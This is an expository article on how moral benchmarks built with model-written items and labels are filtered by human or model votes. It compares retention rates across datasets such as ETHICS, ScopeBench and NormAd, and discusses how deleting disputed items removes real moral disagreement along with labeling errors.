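# Dropping human-rejected items from moral benchmarks, and the drift toward easy consensus

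## How machine-labeled moral items are made, checked and thrown out

A moral benchmark is a fixed set of questions about right and wrong, or about what people value, each paired with an answer. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, predicts human moral judgment. They ask the model every question and report the share of its replies that match the answers. A question together with its answer is called an *item*. A typical item describes in a sentence or two what somebody did, and its answer is "wrong" or "not wrong". Other items give a social norm, or a value that might bear on a decision, and the model has to say whether it applies.

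*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, one of the best-known moral benchmarks, with more than 130,000 items on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition. A model that does well on it can tell that picking up a penny from the street is usually acceptable and that taking the cash from a wallet lying there is not. Paid online workers wrote most of the scenarios, several workers relabeled each one, and the team threw out the scenarios on which those labels agreed poorly. The final score doesn't show that these scenarios were removed. This kind of filtering is now common in benchmarks whose labels come from a model or a script.

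### Why models write the items, and why people check them

Models can write and label items for far less money than people can. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles for less than $0.003 a label. It was about thirty times cheaper than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and more accurate. The price gap is wider for writing whole questions. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) reports 17,880 model-written question-and-answer pairs, none of them about morality, for $14.34. It estimates that the same work by hand would cost about $6,000, assuming a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day, so the difference would be much larger at ordinary wages.

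Researchers use models to label moral data because there is so much to label. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties at stake in 31,000 everyday situations that people had described, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. GPT-4 listed 218,000 of them and noted whether each one supports or opposes the act. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) required labels on 58 values for each of 5,000 chatbot replies, which would be 290,000 judgments for a single annotator working from scratch. The researchers had GPT-4 do the first pass, and their stated reason was to save money.

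A language model that writes an item, its label or both is the *generator*. The label proposed for an item, before anybody has looked at it, is the *candidate label*. It can come from the generator, a script, or the source from which the builders took the item. The label can also come before the item. For *NormAd*, a benchmark of etiquette in 75 countries, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) fixed the label first and then had GPT-4-turbo write a story to fit it, in which a character follows a local custom ("yes"), breaks it ("no"), or does something on which the custom has no bearing ("neutral"). Such a label is correct only if the generator wrote the story as instructed. Even then, people may read the label differently from the way the builders meant it. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, points out that "neutral" there means that the supplied norm does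 not apply, while the question put to the model is only whether the behavior is acceptable.

Builders check machine-labeled items partly because generators make mistakes. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* that model-written test items are often unrealistic, redundant or off the subject. Sorensen's team likewise did not assume that GPT-4's output was correct or representative. The second reason is specific to tests of values. If a model supplies the answers and no person confirms them, a high score shows only that the tested model agrees with the generator, so builders need human votes to call the result a measure of human judgment.

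Human votes are now the expensive part of making these datasets, and many builders buy few of them. Rao and colleagues paid workers to check 300 of their 2,633 stories, citing cost. Sorensen and colleagues had people check a tenth of their data, and all three annotators approved 91% of the values, rights and duties in that sample. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a model graded every machine-written dilemma, and the author graded 10% by hand. Checking a sample gives an estimate of the whole set's quality, but the unchecked items stay in even if people would have rejected them. When people vote on every item, builders can use the votes to decide which items to keep.

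### One item from start to finish

Take an invented case. A builder has a generator write short everyday scenarios and label each one, and among the results is this:

> Maya has some savings. Her brother asks to borrow $1,500 to repair his car. She says no because she does not lend money to family.

The builder shows the scenario and its candidate label, "wrong", to three people, called *validators*, who each vote on whether the label is right. Some projects use a second model for this. Rao's team had GPT-4 look for faulty stories before any worker saw them, and discarded 93. The builder then applies a *filter rule*, a condition on the votes that an item must meet to stay in the benchmark. A common rule is that at least two of the three validators must agree with the label. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to cut 4,345 candidate norms to 3,323. A stricter builder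 might require all three votes.

If the item passes, its candidate label becomes the *gold label*, the single answer against which the builder will score every model. If it fails, the builder usually deletes it. With three validators and two possible answers, only four things can happen to Maya:

| Votes for "wrong" | Do most validators reject the label? | Do the validators disagree with one another? | Rule: at least 2 of 3 | Rule: all 3 |
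|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | kept | kept |
| 2 | no | yes | kept | deleted |
| 1 | yes | yes | deleted | deleted |
| 0 | yes | no | deleted | deleted |

The middle columns show two different grounds for deletion. A *rejected item* is one whose candidate label most validators reject, and a *split item* is one on which the validators disagree with one another. With no votes for "wrong", Maya's item is rejected but not split, because all three validators think she did nothing wrong and only the generator labeled her act wrong. With one vote, it is both rejected and split. With two, it is split but not rejected, because the label has a majority and one validator dissents. The lenient rule deletes only rejected items, so it keeps an item whose label has a 2-to-1 majority. The strict rule deletes items that are rejected or split.

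If validators may also answer "it depends", three validators can each pick a different answer, leaving no majority to set the gold label. This happens more readily when validators label the item without seeing the candidate label, and the builder then compares their majority with it. *SciNLI* (2022), a dataset about how sentences in scientific papers relate to each other, was built this way. A script labeled each pair of sentences according to the phrase that linked them, and three experts then labeled 8,044 pairs. The experts' majority label matched the script's for 6,904 pairs, and the benchmark excludes the other 1,140. About 400 of those, or 5% of all the pairs the experts labeled, had no majority. In the remaining 740 or so, the majority chose a different label from the script's.

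Items can also fail because nobody could sensibly label them. Suppose the generator has Maya refuse the loan and, in the next sentence, has her brother thank her for the money. The story contradicts itself, so no verdict on Maya is right. If validators can only choose "agree" or "disagree", a conscientious one will probably disagree, and the benchmark will drop the broken item with the same votes on record as an item whose label people rejected. Some builders let validators report such items. In *MSciNLI* (2024), the successor to SciNLI, experts could mark a pair "unclear". *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025), which had models write moral scenarios and arguments about them, added a "bad samples" option next to the score. Annotators used it for 87 of 1,090 arguments. Most of the 87 argued for the opposite of what the generator had been told to defend. Without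 that option, all 87 would have been counted as incorrect moral reasoning or, worse, as correct.

Filter rules can also combine several conditions. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of short phrases and kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators picked the intended phrase as the better one and at least four identified the intended kind of standard (for example, moral rather than etiquette). The pair's moral rating also had to fall within set limits. They kept 227 of 242 pairs. A pair could fail because annotators disagreed about which phrase was better, or because they agreed on that but considered it a question of etiquette, and the number of deleted pairs does not show how many failed for each reason.

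Back to Maya. Say that two validators confirm "wrong" and the lenient rule applies. The gold label is now "wrong", and the third validator's opinion plays no further part. A tested model that finds her refusal acceptable loses exactly as much as it would for approving of theft. If only one validator confirms the label, the item vanishes, and it vanishes from the arithmetic too. A builder who starts with 1,000 candidates and keeps 800 computes the score as

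accuracy = (kept items on which the model's answer matches the gold label) ÷ (kept items).

A model that matches the reference answer on 720 of the 800 scored items gets 90%, however it would have answered the 200 excluded items. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) excludes items without a usable majority from the denominator and describes the majority label "as a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

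Items can be dropped in two rounds, because researchers reuse one another's data. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) starts from MoralChoice, an existing set of dilemmas with two possible actions each. Of the dilemmas labeled highly ambiguous in that set, it keeps only those where annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks the moral rule in question.

Builders can repair a problem item instead of deleting it. When GPT-4's repeated answers to a case were too inconsistent, Yao and colleagues had three annotators with psychology degrees revise the label. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, replaced a moral or a wrong answer option in 152 fables. Deletion takes the least work, and it was also familiar to builders who came from language processing.

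### Where the habit came from

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented 570,152 pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the second sentences and the first labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people each gave a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, so the team marked them with a dash and left them out of training and testing. In another 6.8%, the majority disagreed with the sentence's writer, and the team kept the pair with the majority's label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) followed the same procedure and stated that the dashed items "should not be used in standard evaluations".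 SciNLI (2022) also dropped pairs whose majority disagreed with the first label.

The procedure is reasonable for this kind of task, partly because its designers could remove ambiguity by setting a rule. Bowman's team discuss two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. The team therefore had every pair describe a single scene, which made one answer correct by convention, and a person who still gave another had most likely slipped. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grants that a single true answer makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird. She argues that it often makes no sense for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, where people who are paying full attention give different answers. She keeps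 the word "error" for lapses of attention and the like, and calls the rest variation. If all disagreement came from carelessness, more votes should produce a clear winner. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, which is some evidence for Plank's view.

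Convention can't settle a moral question such as whether someone wronged her brother. ETHICS deals with this difficulty by limiting itself to clear-cut cases. It recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The paper states these limits openly, and within them, discarding low-agreement scenarios is consistent with what it set out to measure.

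When a machine writes the labels, dropping items that human validators reject also serves to catch the generator's mistakes. If one of three validators votes "wrong", the generator may have made a mistake or the validator may have clicked carelessly. People may also disagree about the moral question itself, such as what siblings owe one another. In that case nobody made a mistake, and the benchmark has lost one of the questions on which moral judgment is hardest to predict. The filter deletes the item in all three cases. The issue is how much a practice developed for questions with one right answer changes a test of moral judgment, and how much of a model's score depends on the deleted questions.

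## The filtering rules in use and how much they remove

The share of candidate items that survive a filter is its *retention rate*, which can range from a third to nine tenths. Readers can't tell from the rate alone whether the candidates were poor or the rule was strict. They also need to know who proposed the labels, what the validators saw when they voted, and how many votes an item needed to stay.

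### Asking people to confirm a label

Liang and colleagues published their counts and the votes on the norms they kept, so ScopeBench shows in some detail how the two-of-three rule works in practice. Every norm in it is labeled either "universal", meaning that it binds everybody, as the ban on torture does, or "specific", meaning that it belongs to one culture, like the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. Each norm's candidate label came from its source, not from a model. Norms from human-rights treaties, medical ethics codes and general ethics datasets started as universal, while norms from a survey of people in 49 countries or from existing collections of cultural norms started as specific. The candidate label is therefore a guess and can easily be wrong, since somebody who answers a survey about local customs may describe one that people keep nearly everywhere.

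Three validators reviewed each norm. The team chose researchers with native-level knowledge of the culture for the specific norms and people with broad cross-cultural backgrounds for the universal ones. Validators saw the norm, its country or dataset of origin, and the proposed label, then marked whether they agreed with the label and justified their answer in two or three sentences. The team kept the 3,323 norms (76.5%) that won at least two votes and discarded the other 1,022, all of which count as rejected items whatever other flaws they had. The paper also describes merging duplicates after the vote but gives 3,323 as the count both before and after, so the merging either removed nothing or is already in these figures.

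The team reviewed a random sample of the discarded items and found many hospitality customs, conventions of respect within the family, and food rules with a religious background, each a local form of a widely held value. Liang and colleagues call the exclusion of such norms "a feature rather than a defect", since a benchmark with only two labels has no good place for them. They also take the discard rate as a sign that the validators really checked the labels. Both points are fair for the test they set out to build, but that test has few questions about norms when it is hard to judge how widely they apply, and a chatbot that talks to people from many countries will encounter many such norms.

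Among the norms that stayed, 97.4% had all three votes. Only 85 passed on a two-to-one vote, and about 68 of these carry the universal label, where unanimity falls to 93.0%. The votes are oddly one-sided for a set that lost almost a quarter of its candidates, which bears on why the discarded norms failed. Liang and colleagues warn that these percentages describe the set after filtering and are a poor measure of how hard the judgment is. For a better estimate, they gave 100 of the kept norms, half of each label, to two new annotators who saw only the text, without the proposed label or the source. The two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With two equally common labels, 0.78 means the same answer on roughly 89 norms in 100. After a third person settled their disagreements, their answers matched the gold label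 94% of the time. So even on norms that had passed the filter, people agreed less when they saw only the text. Part of the gap may come from expertise, because the original validators of the specific norms knew the culture in question.

A rule can also keep an item unless enough validators reject it. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tests models that act on a user's behalf on shopping sites and discussion forums. GPT-4o wrote 1,020 pairs for the test, 60 for each of 17 countries, each with a user's request and a local norm that the request breaks. In one pair, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby, and the norm is that a clock is an unlucky gift there. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus then judged whether each norm was accurate and relevant to the request, and the team kept only the pairs that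 both models approved on both counts. The team checked the remaining norms against Google results. Finally, three native annotators per country marked each norm "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Unsure", and the team removed any norm with at least two "Incorrect" votes.

Of the 1,020 pairs, 618 (60.6%) survived. The team reports only one total for the whole procedure, so the human vote may have removed most of the other 402 pairs or hardly any. The voting rule is lenient, since it removes a norm only after two rejections, whereas ScopeBench requires two confirmations to keep one. A norm with one "Correct" and two "Unsure" votes stays in, as would one with three "Unsure" votes, so an obscure custom can survive.

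During generation, Qiu and colleagues excluded by hand the norms on which people within a country disagree a lot, because the benchmark treats norms as belonging to whole countries. This probably helps explain why the annotators later agreed so well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 means full agreement.

### Asking people to agree with one another

Some benchmark builders filter mainly on whether validators agree with each other, and less on whether they agree with the proposed label. Suppose an item describes Maya refusing to lend her brother money, the generator labels her refusal "wrong", and all five validators find it acceptable. A rule that requires validators to confirm the label deletes the item, while a rule that requires only agreement among them can keep it and change the gold label to "not wrong". The second rule lets the builder correct the generator's mistakes and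 lose only the items on which validators disagree.

ETHICS is the older model for rules of this kind, and Hendrycks and colleagues set a different threshold for almost every task:

- For justice, for duties and for short everyday scenarios, five workers relabeled each example, and it stayed if at least four agreed.
- For virtues, three workers judged ten candidate character traits per scenario: the true one, one from a contrasting scenario, and eight random ones. A trait stayed only if all three workers agreed.
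- For well-being, where the task is to order scenarios from more to less pleasant, seven workers re-ranked each neighboring pair in a set. The set stayed if a majority agreed with all of its comparisons.
- For longer everyday stories, the team took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. A post stayed if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them backed the same verdict.

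Percentages are a poor guide to which of these rules is strictest, because three people can all agree by luck, while a hundred voters will hardly ever reach 95% agreement that way. The Reddit votes also differ from the workers' labels. They are the total upvotes on all comments that gave a clear verdict, so a single popular comment could supply most of the votes for a post.

For the worker-written examples, the appendix says that an example stayed when "at least 4 out of the 5 agreed". It doesn't specify what happened when four workers agreed with one another but contradicted the writer. The Reddit posts had no earlier label, so the readers' verdict became the label, and posts were removed for disagreement when fewer than 95% of readers gave the same verdict.

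The published counts for ETHICS are all from after cleaning, so they can't be used to calculate a retention rate. Even a known rate would miss scenarios that were never written because the team avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. The team also removed Reddit posts that were highly political or sexual.

The team did keep some of the disputed posts. It put about 1,000 stories on which readers had split almost evenly, with between 40% and 60% for a verdict, into a separate collection, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could be used to identify controversial stories. It mostly could not. The three models scored 56%, 58% and 69% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. If an item's *consensus level* is the share of people who give the majority verdict, the main set has posts with a consensus level of 95% or more, and the separate collection has posts at 60% or less. A story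 on which four readers in five side with the poster is in neither, although much ordinary moral disagreement is of that kind.

### Letting models vote

Some benchmark builders have used a second model to validate candidate items and have discarded many of them. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize the value that a short Russian text expresses. The values were the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, power and benevolence. The models did not have to judge whether anyone in the text acted rightly.

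Chetvergov and colleagues used ValueLlama, a model built for labeling values, to propose a label for each text in a large pool. GPT-4.1-mini then relabeled 43,165 of the texts, with the option of answering "none". They kept only the 14,516 texts (33.6%) that both models gave the same value. The second model confirmed 57.6% of the texts that ValueLlama had labeled "power" but only 19.2% of those labeled "stimulation", meaning novelty and excitement. To keep the easy values from dominating, the team took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, 1,000 in all. This selection doesn't bring back the harder texts within each value, because the filter had already removed them.

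Filtering by model vote can also favor conflict. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) wanted scenarios that people with different priorities would disagree about. They drew pairs of values from a longer, 19-value version of Schwartz's list and had a model write a first-person dilemma for each pair, ending in an open request for advice, along with two short replies that each favor one of the values. Three models then judged whether the two sides of each scenario really conflict, whether both are about equally defensible, and whether the wording favors one of them. The models also named the main value behind each reply, and the filter dropped a scenario if that value was unclear or did not match the pair used to generate it.

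This rule keeps the kind of question that a consensus rule removes, because the models vote on which value a reply expresses, not on which reply is right. People may agree that one reply favors security and the other freedom and still disagree about which to follow. The rule's weakness is that no person took part in the vote. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on earlier studies in which models labeled Schwartz values about as well as people do, but those studies don't show that people would find the two sides equally defensible. GPT-5, one of the validators, was also one of the two models that wrote the scenarios. After filtering, 1,501 scenarios remained. Poole and Jahanbakhsh mention 12 for each of 132 pairs, which would make 1,584, but their description of the filter doesn't include the number discarded, and the generator may have written more than 12 for some pairs.

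Hendrycks and colleagues also used models to make ETHICS harder. They repeatedly trained two small language models on most of the candidate examples, measured the models' errors on the rest, and put the examples with the largest errors into a "Hard Test" set. The best model they evaluated averaged 71.0% on the normal test set and 47.9% on the hard one. Some of that drop may come from wrong or disputed labels rather than harder questions, since such labels also produce large errors. The paper mentions an extra round of consensus cleaning for the normal test set and none for the hard one.

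### Filtering again at reuse, and replacing instead of deleting

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, which filtered the borrowed MoralChoice dilemmas a second time, measures how often a model picks the rule-breaking option, and how that changes when, for instance, the person in danger becomes a relative. The measure only makes sense if exactly one of the two options breaks the rule. The authors therefore went back to the labels that three annotators had given the 680 high-ambiguity dilemmas in the set. The annotators' answers to whether each action breaks the moral rule in question came out like this:

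| | Action 2 breaks the rule | Action 2 does not | No agreement on action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1 breaks the rule** | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| **Action 1 does not** | 535 | 65 | 20 |
| **No agreement on action 1** | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The study kept the 535 and the 9, for a total of 544 dilemmas, or 80.0%. Of the 136 it dropped, annotators agreed on 94, judging that neither action breaks the rule in 65 and that both do in 29. They disagreed on only 42. Over two thirds of the dropped dilemmas were therefore removed because they didn't fit the experiment, so the 20% removal rate doesn't measure moral disagreement. As in the value-tension scenarios, the filter requires annotators to agree on how to describe the actions, not on what to do. People can agree that killing the leader of a gang of kidnappers breaks the rule against killing and still disagree about whether to do it.

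The next cut was larger, from 544 dilemmas to 302. GPT-4o wrote altered versions of each dilemma, with more vivid suffering, for example, or with a family member as the victim, and a manual review removed versions that were unnatural or not feasible. The losses were very uneven across the set's ten moral rules. Judging by the number of surviving versions, at least 49 of the 55 dilemmas about killing remained, but at most 18 of the 67 about breaking promises did. The promise dilemmas were lost unintentionally, because it is harder to add vivid suffering or a family victim to a broken promise.

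Filters can also accumulate unplanned when one benchmark reuses another's items. About 290 of ScopeBench's 975 universal norms come from ETHICS, which had already dropped the scenarios its own workers disagreed on. Liang's 76.5% covers only the later selection for ScopeBench.

Replacing rejected items keeps a dataset from shrinking as they are removed. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) does this in a neighboring field, with scenarios meant to evoke a particular emotion. GPT-4o wrote most of the candidates, two people checked each one, and a checker who rejected a scenario could write another in its place. This left 294 scenarios, which the researchers' own review cut to 270. The 92% retention rate for that last step doesn't reflect how many of the 294 were replacements. Replacement doesn't protect difficult cases either. The final review required every scenario to evoke its emotion unambiguously,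 so plainer scenarios probably replaced subtle ones.

### The rules side by side

The table adds the moral phrase pairs of Liga and colleagues and, for comparison, SciNLI, which has no moral content.

| Dataset | Who or what proposed the label | Who voted | What an item needed to stay | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | the norm's source | 3 people | 2 of 3 confirm the label | 3,323 of 4,345 | 76.5% |
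| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2 models, the authors, 3 people | a pass from both models and the authors, and fewer than 2 "Incorrect" votes | 618 of 1,020 | 60.6% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, worker-written items | the writer | 3, 5 or 7 people | 3 of 3, 4 of 5, or a majority of 7 | over 100,000 | no starting count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Reddit posts | the readers | 100 votes or more | 95% for one verdict | about 11,000 | no starting count |
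| Chetvergov and colleagues, first stage | ValueLlama | 1 model | exactly the same value | 14,516 of 43,165 | 33.6% |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | the value pair given to the generator | 3 models | balanced conflict, intended values clear | 1,501 | no starting count |
| *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, first cut | the earlier annotators | 3 people | agreement that exactly one action breaks the rule | 544 of 680 | 80.0% |
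| Liga and colleagues | the authors | 5 people | 4 of 5 on each of two questions, and a rating within limits | 227 of 242 | 93.8% |
| SciNLI | a script | 3 people | majority matches the script | 6,904 of 8,044 | 85.8% |

Stricter rules did not consistently remove more items. Liga and colleagues had one of the most demanding rules and lost the fewest items, most likely because they wrote their pairs by hand to be clear. Chetvergov's team needed only one matching vote and lost two thirds of its items, but the voter had to choose from ten values and "none", so a match was far harder to get than a simple "agree". Comparing retention rates across datasets therefore shows little about which rule removes more. Measuring that requires applying different rules to the same items.

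### One set of items under two rules

The Schwartz study allows this comparison. After the two models had done their filtering, Chetvergov and colleagues had people label all 1,000 selected texts, two annotators to each text and twelve annotators in all. The annotators had a short guide to the theory and had to pick one of the ten values for each text. Their screen showed the text and the list of values, without the label the models had chosen. At least one of the two annotators picked the models' label on 950 texts, or 95.0%, and both picked it on 611, or 61.1%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 62.4% of the texts. These three figures are enough to work out how the votes fell:

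| What the two annotators chose | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the models' label | 611 |
| One chose it, the other chose another value | 339 |
| Both chose the same other value | 13 |
| Each chose a different other value | 37 |

A benchmark builder who requires one supporting vote out of two would delete 50 texts, and could accurately report that people backed 95% of the model-written labels. A builder who requires both votes would delete 389 of the same texts, almost eight times as many, and could accurately report 61%. The stricter rule also changes the reasons for deletion. The two people agreed on a value other than the models' choice, which is the clearest sign of a wrong label, in only 13 of the 389 cases. In the other 376 they disagreed with each other.

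The team used all 1,000 texts for their main results, then repeated the analysis on the 950 with at least one supporting vote and on the 611 with two. Average accuracy across 20 models was 68.3% on the full set, 69.1% on the 950, and 70.6% on the 611. These figures imply an accuracy of about 66% on the texts with exactly one supporting vote and about 53% on the 50 with none. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between the full set and the 611.

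The strict rule would have removed almost two fifths of the test and raised the average score by 2.3 points. That is a small effect for so large a cut, but it may understate what such a rule does to a moral benchmark. Many of Schwartz's values are similar, such as tradition and conformity, and two people who choose differently between them may not disagree about anything that matters. The texts had also already passed a harsher selection, which eliminated 28,649 texts because the two models named different values or none. The team collected human labels only for the 1,000 texts it selected from the rest.

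## Wrong label, unclear item or real moral disagreement

In the Schwartz study, the two annotators chose different values for 376 of the 1,000 texts. The votes don't show whether an annotator misread a text, the text was vague, or the two understood "tradition" differently. Any filtered benchmark has this problem, because validators can fail to confirm a label for at least four reasons, and the vote count can look the same for all of them.

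The label may be a mistake. Suppose the generator describes a man who finds a phone on a train and returns it to its owner, and labels his action "wrong". No reader would defend that label.

The text may leave out a fact that the verdict depends on. In Maya's case, one validator may assume that her brother never repaid the last loan, and another that he needs the car to get to a hospital. If they knew which was true, they would agree.

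A validator on the two-hundredth scenario of the day may miss the "not" in "she does not lend money to family" or click the wrong button.

The validators may instead understand the case the same way and still judge it differently. Even if all three are told that the brother always repays his debts, that he can manage by bus, and that Maya would hardly notice the money, one may think that a sister should help when it costs her little, and another that her savings are hers to keep.

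Researchers who study labeling have drawn up similar lists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, reports one by Sandri and colleagues with almost the same four entries: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common in the offensive-language data that Sandri's team examined. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation work. Their list is error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) adds that the question itself can be vague. If the instructions don't cover city names that stand for governments, an annotator may tag "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." as either a place or an organization. In the same way, one validator may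 take "wrong" to mean immoral and another to mean unkind.

Three kinds of evidence help to separate the four reasons:

| Why the item fails | Validators' written reasons | The same validators vote again later | The builder adds the missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is a mistake | They give much the same objection | They reject it again | Nothing changes |
| The text lacks a fact | They assume different things | Some votes may change | The votes converge |
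| A validator slipped | One reason doesn't fit the story or the vote | That validator corrects the vote | Nothing changes |
| They disagree morally | They cite the same facts and weigh them differently | They repeat their votes | They still disagree |

### Written reasons and a second round

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected both written reasons and second votes, though not on moral questions. The task, as in Bowman's corpus, was to judge how one sentence bears on another. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs, with more than one label if they wished, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The team counts a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation for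 it.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator first called this a contradiction because the text says cents, but withdrew the label on the second reading, after two others had pointed out that the first sentence gives only the lowest price.

The annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. Of the 878 different labels that the 500 pairs had received, 129 were errors by the team's definition, leaving 749, or about one and a half per pair. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure that Qiu and colleagues also used, from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good deal of disagreement remained. The team had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so an ordinary dataset would probably show less disagreement.

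The team also tried a rule much like the usual filter, which keeps an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. This raised alpha to 0.69 and removed 236 labels instead of 129. Someone still endorsed at least 107 of those 236 labels after a month and after reading everyone's reasons. The rule raises agreement partly because it removes considered minority answers as well as mistakes.

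Few benchmark builders will copy the full procedure, because each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to nearly 20 minutes of paid work per item. The procedure also fits moral questions imperfectly. Someone who changes their mind about Maya after reading another person's argument may have been careless the first time or may have been persuaded, and both count as errors under the team's definition.

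Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turned these distinctions into a statistical model. The label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five things:

label(i, j, t) ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the answer that people share, and δ_ij is the annotator's own stable departure from it, such as a firm view about what siblings owe each other. β_j is the difficulty of the item, ρ_i is the annotator's general habits, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is any error made on that occasion. One vote per person can't separate a stable view from a one-off error, because either can produce a single unusual vote. Repeated votes can help separate them, because an error usually doesn't recur the way a stable view does.

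Chew and colleagues fitted versions of the model to the sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel's team had collected, using two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on others, partly because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves. When they counted only labels that an annotator gave and later rejected, the odds were somewhat lower on ambiguous pairs, and differences between annotators mattered far more than differences between pairs. This evidence comes from only four annotators, but it suggests that deleting items on which annotators disagree is a poor way to catch labeling mistakes.

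More context doesn't always resolve disagreement either. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people label each of nearly 500 sentence pairs and varied how much context they saw. Disagreement often persisted even with more labels and more context. This further supports Plank's view that such differences are variation rather than error.

*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports a sentence task on which crowdworkers disagreed although typically only one label was correct. They had trouble imagining a situation other than the first that came to mind. A validator who can't think of an innocent reason for Maya's refusal may make the same mistake. People can also agree for a poor reason. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 annotators accepted that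 an advance in technology means an advance in electronics, though there are other kinds of technology. An unclear item can therefore pass a filter with a large majority if most people make the same assumption.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

The meaning of a dissenting vote also depends on what the builder asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* annotation, in which people apply a written guideline whether or not they agree with it, as a content moderator does, from *descriptive* annotation, in which they give their own opinion. Suppose a guideline counts refusing a loan as acceptable unless one has promised it. If a validator votes "wrong" on Maya, either the validator misapplied the guideline or the guideline is unclear. But if the question is "Do you personally think Maya did wrong?",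 the same vote is the validator's opinion, and deleting it removes part of the survey's results.

Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
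| The criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The criteria question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two people. The detailed guidelines produced high agreement on the same posts that had divided the other groups. The guidelines may not have changed anyone's opinion about what is hateful, so the high agreement shows that people can apply the rule, but not that they agree with it.

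The group with the short definition matters most for moral benchmarks. Its members had instructions that sounded like a rule, but they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own views. ScopeBench's validators were in a similar position, since their questionnaire defined "universal" and "culturally specific" in one sentence each. When a validator in this position rejects a label, nobody can tell whether they misapplied the definition or hold a different view of the norm. Röttger and colleagues call datasets that neither encourage nor discourage opinion an "undesirable middle ground".

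Some researchers have since built on the descriptive side. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sorts labeling tasks into three levels and treats disagreement as information to keep at the most subjective level, where people draw on their own experiences and beliefs. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) was a competition on four datasets of offensive, abusive or sexist language that preserve every annotator's vote. About 30 teams submitted predictions of how the votes were distributed. All annotators agreed on 86% of the items in one dataset but only 42% in another, whose makers had deliberately picked tweets likely to divide people.

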